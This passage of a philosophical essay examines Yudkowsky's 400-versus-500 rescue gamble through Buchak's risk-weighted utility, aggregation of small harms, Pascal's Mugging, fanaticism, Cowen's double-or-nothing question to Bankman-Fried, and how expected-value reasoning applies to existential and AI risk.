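Buchak defends caution differently, by reweighting the probabilities without changing the value of each life. Her rule starts with the value of the worst possible result, then adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement and r is a risk function that never decreases and has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The gamble at worst saves nobody, and the only improvement is saving 500, so it is worth r(0.9) × 500. The sure rescue is worth 400, so it ranks higher if r(0.9) is below 0.8.

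Choosing the sure rescue takes a lot of caution. In Buchak's own example, a worker who squares probabilities turns down a start-up job with an expected utility of 4.01 for a dull job with a certain utility of 4, because the start-up's risk-weighted value is only about 3.1. Someone that cautious would still take Yudkowsky's gamble, since r(0.9) = 0.81 gives it a risk-weighted value of 405 lives, against 400 for the sure rescue. Cubing the probabilities gives r(0.9) = 0.73, which puts the sure rescue ahead.

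Buchak argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to weight outcomes exactly by their probabilities, because that is only one way to combine them into a single value. She thinks some consistent attitudes to risk are still unreasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of a car accident. It is hard to say where reasonable caution ends, and a rescuer with r(0.9) just under 0.8 isn't obviously too cautious. But her theory permits the Allais choices by giving up the independence axiom, so anyone convinced by Gustafsson's money pumps will reject it.

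She also argues for extra caution when choosing for other people. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice is safe but helps less. Buchak thinks he could reasonably choose either for himself, but that someone choosing for him without knowing his attitude to risk should choose ice. Her rule is to follow the other person's attitude to risk when it is known, and otherwise to adopt the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

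This doesn't support the sure 400 when nobody knows who the 400 are. Each person in the crowd then has a 20% chance of dying under the "sure" rescue and a 10% chance under the gamble, so nobody could complain that the gamble took too much risk with their life. If the 400 are known in advance, they do have a complaint, but it comes from the conflict between their interests and those of the other 100, not from their attitude to risk. Caution on behalf of each person therefore doesn't justify caution about the total number saved.

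A rescuer who has r(0.9) = 0.75 and applies it to the number of lives chooses the sure rescue. But if each of the 500 people applies the same function to their own survival, they all prefer the gamble, since r(0.9) can't be lower than r(0.8). Nebel makes a related objection to Buchak in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, arguing that following her method can mean choosing against the unanimous preferences of rational people.

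Other critics question the rule about choosing for others. Thoma points out that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain why people may blame a decision-maker for too much risk but not for too much caution. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, disagrees with Buchak and holds that choices affecting other people should maximise expected welfare, without risk aversion. Luc Bovens, whom Thoma also discusses, defends a decision-maker who can't let a terrible outcome happen while they are in charge. Thoma replies that if attitudes to risk are the decision-maker's prerogative, it is unclear why only the cautious ones count as reasonable.

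In a July talk, Buchak (2026) closely linked taking risks for another person to distributing benefits and burdens across people. That approach has some appeal in the case of the acquaintance's shoulder. In the 400/500 choice, though, concern for whoever does worst could favour the gamble, because the sure rescue leaves a hundred people to die.

### Hiccups, sharks and dust specks

Yudkowsky's claim that enough hiccups would outweigh a shark attack is about adding up harms of different kinds. Its main support is the argument in the 2008 post that moves in small steps from torture to dust specks.

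Many readers of the post refused to add the harms. One said a dust speck registered as zero on his torture scale. Another compared the specks to taking a millilitre of water from each of a great many people, which does far less harm than taking all of one person's water. But that comparison adds up water instead of harm. If losing a millilitre does no harm, the total harm is zero however many people lose one, and Yudkowsky can agree. His argument needs only that a speck or a hiccup is slightly bad.

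Some people accept that and still say that avoiding torture has absolute priority. Yudkowsky replies that the lesser value, avoiding hiccups, would then have no influence at all, because almost any decision might make torture or death very slightly more or less likely, and that difference would settle it. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same observation about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If the law against harming humans had strict priority, the other two laws would never affect the robots' behaviour. People who call life priceless don't give it strict priority in practice, since they drive an extra mile to save $10, which slightly raises their risk of dying.

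That is a good answer to absolute priority, but on a less extreme view, small harms add up towards a ceiling, so that a thousand hiccups are worse than ten but no number of them is as bad as the shark attack. Hiccups would then still matter in everyday decisions. But the billionth hiccup would add almost nothing to the total, although it is as unpleasant for the person who has it as the first was. And at some step in the chain, a person with this view must prefer the slightly milder harm even though it has a googol times as many victims. That is hard to accept, but so is torturing someone for 50 years to spare other people a speck of dust each.

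The 400/500 choice doesn't depend on any of this, because it compares deaths with deaths. Someone who thinks that no number of hiccups could outweigh one death can still take the gamble. The daughter argument doesn't even require adding one person's survival to another's, because the gamble improves everyone's chance of surviving.

### Dividing instead of multiplying

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, reversed Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply" in a post called "Shut Up and Divide?" Yudkowsky starts with his concern for one person and multiplies it by the number of people. Wei Dai noticed that his concern for humanity as a whole was limited, so he decided it was crazy to care much about random individuals he came across. He wrote that both ways of changing one's emotions seemed to have largely worked, and asked what principle could decide between them.

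Arithmetic can't settle whether someone should choose the option with the larger expected number of lives saved. They can multiply their concern for one person by a million when a million people are at risk, but multiplication doesn't determine how much they should care about the one. A reader answered that he wanted to want to help strangers and found no matching wish to care about them less. That explains his own choice, but it gives no reason to someone who doesn't want to want to help strangers.

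Dividing doesn't change which rescue is better, since 450 lives still outweigh 400 if each matters a thousandth as much, but it does change how much a rescuer would give up to save them. For someone who multiplies, Yudkowsky is plainly right that discomfort hardly counts against a life. But someone who divides far enough could decide that their own peace of mind matters more than the lives of 50 strangers, without making an arithmetic mistake.

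## How the argument fares when humanity's survival is at stake

About 8 billion people are alive, so an effort that cuts the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. There is a 99% chance that the effort will make no difference to whether humanity survives, but someone who is risk-neutral about lives should still value it as highly as saving 80 million people for certain. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life, saving that many people with mosquito nets would cost $440 billion, if there were that many children for nets to save.

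Before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky (2006) argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that people respond too weakly to existential risks because they can't feel the difference between large numbers. In one experiment he cites, people would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the danger from drinking water raised the amount people would pay only fourfold. He also suspects that donors prefer gambles that are more likely to succeed and overlook the stakes, which is the mistake he finds in the 400/500 choice.

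An early LessWrong post, *The mind-killer*, goes further and concludes that reducing existential risk must be the best contribution anyone can make if they place a non-negligible value on future generations. This doesn't follow, because the calculation must include how much the risk can be reduced as well as how large it is. For example, there is no reason to work on a 50% risk of extinction that nobody can change.

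In the 400/500 choice, Yudkowsky supplies the probabilities. When humanity's survival is at stake, somebody has to estimate them, and his own chapter gives reasons to be wary of such estimates. In a study he describes, people who put the odds that they were right at a million to one or higher were right only 90% of the time. He also calls his own earlier forecast of a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025 "complete gibberish".

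### The last 500 people

Early readers of "Circular Altruism" found a case in which the same multiplication favours the sure rescue. Suppose the 500 are the last people alive and 400 are enough to rebuild. The gamble then carries a 10% chance of extinction. If V is the number of people who will live later, provided humanity survives, the totals are:

- sure rescue: 400 + V
- gamble: 0.9 × (500 + V) = 450 + 0.9V

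The sure rescue is better once V exceeds 500. A community of 400 that merely replaced itself would pass that number in two generations.

Someone who saves the 400 here can accept both of Yudkowsky's premises, that every life counts equally and that outcomes should be weighted by their probabilities. They choose the sure rescue because the number of people saved today is no longer a good measure of what is at stake.

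The result depends on 400 survivors being enough to rebuild. If 400 survivors had an 80% chance of rebuilding and 500 had a 90% chance, the overall chance of rebuilding would be 80% under the sure rescue and 81% under the gamble. The gamble would then be the better choice however large V was.

Reinhardt (2015), in *Orbital Altruism*, turns the case into a story. The last person awake is on a habitable planet, with 5,000 frozen colonists on a faulty ship above, and must choose between landing 4,000 for certain and a 90% chance of landing all 5,000. Reinhardt then asks what readers would do with twenty such ships. If the ships fail independently, gambling on all of them saves 90,000 people on average instead of 80,000, and the chance of losing everyone is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all share one defect, the chance of losing everyone is still 10%. But taking the certain option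 for one ship and gambling on the other nineteen removes that danger and lowers the expected number saved by only 500.

The daughter argument loses its force in this case. If the last 500 people cared only about their own survival, they would all still choose the gamble, but the people who stand to lose from it don't exist yet.

Whether to count future people at all is a question about value that we can't settle by multiplying. In the *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky said that creating a life is worth less than saving one, but not ten times less. Even if creating a life were worth only a tenth as much as saving one, the sure rescue would be the better choice once V passed 5,000. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes another view, that humanity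 itself is an existing thing of value that people have reason to conserve. Someone who holds this view could choose the sure rescue without counting any descendants.

A commenter under *The Allais Paradox and the Dilemma of Utility vs. Certainty* wrote that he would choose the certain death of half of humanity over a 50% chance that everyone dies. With 8 billion people alive, both options mean 4 billion expected deaths, but he reasoned that half of humanity could probably recover.

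Yudkowsky seems to agree about what to count. In the 2014 conversation, he set the value of humanity's whole future at one and ranked dangers by their chance of destroying it, so that a 90% chance is ninety times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought the line between extinction and lesser catastrophes was too blurred for this ranking to help much. He argued that nobody really understands why modern growth began, so a disaster with many survivors might still end that growth for good. If he's right, it is very hard to know when 400 survivors would be enough to preserve humanity's future.

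### A stranger asks for five dollars

If V can be enormous, even absurdly small chances of saving it start to matter. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but 3^^^^3 is so large that multiplying it by any ordinary small probability still gives an enormous number of expected deaths.

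The difficulty comes from a standard way of assigning probabilities, which makes a hypothesis half as likely for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But a short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. In a 2013 sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky points out that the problem arises even without a mugger, because someone who weights every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results gets a sum that does not converge.

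Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and that he had no satisfactory solution. Three months later he told readers to "shut up and multiply". He could consistently take the gamble in the 400/500 choice and still refuse to give the mugger five dollars, because the 400/500 choice involves no fantastic numbers. Still, in refusing the mugger he let a feeling override a calculation, and he couldn't state the rule behind that feeling.

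The economist Robin Hanson has proposed treating a claim to control the fate of a huge number of people as improbable in proportion to that number, because very few people can be in such a position. This deals with the mugger, but Yudkowsky worries that it makes people too hard to convince. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the person with the five dollars still refuses to believe that so many lives are at stake.

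The penalty is less of an obstacle to more ordinary hopes. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and puts the starting probability that the people of one small planet would decide its fate at about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, which is little compared with the roughly one million bits a second that a person's eyes send to the brain. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends penalties like this. They would rule out the worst long shots but still let someone act on good evidence of a small but not tiny chance.

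### Is concern about AI a mugging?

Yudkowsky came to regret the name "Pascal's Mugging" because people began using it for any charitable appeal with high stakes. He traces the mistake to a misreading of Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. In his view, the wager is bad because the probability is low. He thinks people alive today should expect to find medium-sized chances of affecting humanity's future, so they have no reason to pursue tiny ones.

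His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bears this out. They think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a discussion from the University of Texas, finds their claims poorly supported, which is an objection to their probabilities. Someone who accepted those probabilities would hardly need an argument about small probabilities to be alarmed. Others in the field give lower figures, though not tiny ones. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who work on AI safety put the odds of extinction at 10%, 20%, 50% or even 99%.

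But the chance of a disaster is different from the chance that one person's help prevents it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a billion dollars would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $100 donation then has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and saves eight lives on average. Yudkowsky answers that in every large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome, and that the reasoning becomes Pascalian only when the whole project has a tiny chance of success. That seems right, but the argument for donating then depends on whether a billion dollars would really cut the risk by a percentage point.

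### Long shots worth taking

Carlsmith defends some gambles that will probably fail. In *On expected utility, part 2*, he prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain, and thinks a career spent preventing a 1% existential risk can be worthwhile.

One of his arguments uses an urn with 100 balls, each equally likely to be drawn, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the thousand, has the same chance of being saved if he is reassigned to ball 2. Spreading the others evenly across the balls in the same way leaves ten people assigned to each ball. Ten people are then saved for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

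The same method works on the 400/500 choice. If we divide the chances into ten equal parts, the gamble saves 500 people in nine of them and nobody in the tenth. Moving 50 rescues from each of the nine to the tenth leaves 450 people saved in every part. The gamble is then as good as saving 450 people for certain, which is better than saving 400. This may be the best argument for the gamble, because it reaches 450 without assuming that a chance of saving lives is worth the probability multiplied by the number of lives.

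The argument assumes that each rescue is worth the same no matter who else survives, which is false if the 500 people are the last alive. Saving 450 of them for certain would be far better than a 90% chance of saving all 500, because it removes the chance of extinction. Moving a rescue from one possible outcome to another is no longer neutral when humanity needs survivors in every outcome.

Carlsmith also shows how accepting ordinary gambles can commit someone to accepting long shots. Someone who is indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and a coin flip for twice as many must, after seven flips, be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better still, so they should prefer it to saving one person for certain. If value has no upper limit, adding more flips leads to a minute chance of an enormous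 prize that beats any certain good, a conclusion that philosophers call fanaticism. Carlsmith sees this as a warning sign and is interested in theories that limit how large value can get.

Yudkowsky's argument for torture over dust specks in "Circular Altruism" has the same form, a series of small steps that each look acceptable. Since he relied on such steps there, he needs a reason to stop before they lead to giving in to Pascal's mugger. One option is to ignore chances below some threshold. In a comment from around the time of *Pascal's Muggle*, he said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-time chance of 0.1%, but that 10% was much too high to ignore. This is a sensible working habit, but as a principle it conflicts with his second premise and gives odd results when small chances come from a series of larger ones.

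### Doubling the world or losing it

The economist Tyler Cowen put such a series to Sam Bankman-Fried in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a leading donor to effective altruism. He agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total happiness. When Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should.

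Cowen next asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. *Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox* quotes the question as a challenge to utilitarianism. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the value, since people might have colonised it anyway. On that assumption, he was willing to keep playing. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble the world into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable one.

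One round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. Ten rounds multiply it by about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is only about 0.1%. The whole expected gain comes from the case in which all ten bets succeed and there are 1,024 Earths. Another round always raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, and someone who never stops is certain to lose everything. Yudkowsky uses money pumps against people with inconsistent preferences, but here a consistent preference also leads to a certain loss through a series of individually attractive bets.

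Ignoring small chances doesn't help much. A person who ignores any chance below 0.1% would reject eleven rounds offered together, because humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 0.06%, but would accept the same eleven rounds offered one at a time.

The case for taking Cowen's bet also depends much more on how much the additional lives count than the case for the rescue gamble does. In the 400/500 choice, the gamble would still be better if the last hundred people each counted half as much as the others. Cowen's game is worth playing once only if the second Earth adds at least 96% as much value as the first. Anyone who cares even slightly more about keeping the existing world than about creating a second one should therefore refuse the bet, but can still gamble to save the 500.

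FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had presented him as a positive example in a podcast, added a note saying it no longer did. His answer to Cowen may reflect his appetite for risk, but the fraud was a different matter because FTX's customers had not agreed to let him bet their money.

### Caution about extinction

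Buchak's reweighting of probabilities strengthens the case for the sure rescue when the people at risk are the last survivors. A rescuer who squares probabilities compares 400 + V with 0.81 × (500 + V), and prefers the sure rescue once V reaches 27.

If extinction is the worst that can happen, caution strengthens the case for working on existential risk when survival is already likely, but weakens it for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Squaring the probabilities to reflect caution makes a rise in the chance of survival from 90% to 91% count as 1.8 percentage points, but a rise from 20% to 21% count as only 0.4.

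Extinction may not be the worst outcome, though. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of leading to a future full of suffering, worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +20. But squaring the probability of the good future gives −100 + (0.36 × 200), or −28, so this cautious person should prefer extinction. The figures are invented, and a more hopeful forecast would reverse the result. Still, Buchak advises extra caution when choosing for other people, and it would be alarming if that advice favoured human extinction. Such a result would be more reason to doubt the advice than to doubt the value of survival.

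A person can also be cautious about their own contribution rather than about how the world goes. If they square the probability of success, a 1% chance of saving all 8 billion people is worth 800,000 lives instead of 80 million. Someone who thinks this way will tend to favour mosquito nets, which almost certainly help somebody. Yudkowsky's complaint about warm feelings has some force here. Carlsmith asks whether a person who passes up the better chance for everyone is really trying to help, or trying to be someone who saved a life.

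### Yudkowsky's own limits

Yudkowsky thinks people should keep to some rules even when breaking them seems to have better consequences. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", another 2008 post, he argues that evolution has left people prone to believe sincerely that they should seize power or break the rules for everyone's good. So when someone calculates that a betrayal would be for the best, the result is partly evidence of a mistake in the calculation.

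Multiplying lives by probabilities can support a rule against fraud. Suppose a man concludes that a fraud would save 1,000 lives, but such conclusions are right one time in ten, and acting on a wrong one leads to 500 deaths. On average, the fraud then saves 100 lives and causes 450 deaths. If he is honest about how often people like him are mistaken, he will see that following the rule is expected to save more lives.

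In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a bleak post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI near zero and suggested that people no longer motivated by hope should try to improve the odds anyway. He measured their progress in log odds, so that doubling the chance of survival from one in a million counts for about as much as doubling it from 1%. With 8 billion people alive, the first improvement saves 8,000 expected lives and the second saves 80 million. Measuring progress in log odds may keep up morale, but it isn't a way to choose between projects.

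In the same post, Yudkowsky warns against acting as if a doomed plan will work because it offers the only hope. People who allow themselves one convenient assumption tend to add others, and three assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true have one chance in a thousand of all being true. He also rules out desperate crimes. He doesn't believe that any extreme and unethical act would actually save the world, though even a small chance of saving humanity's whole future could seem to justify almost anything.
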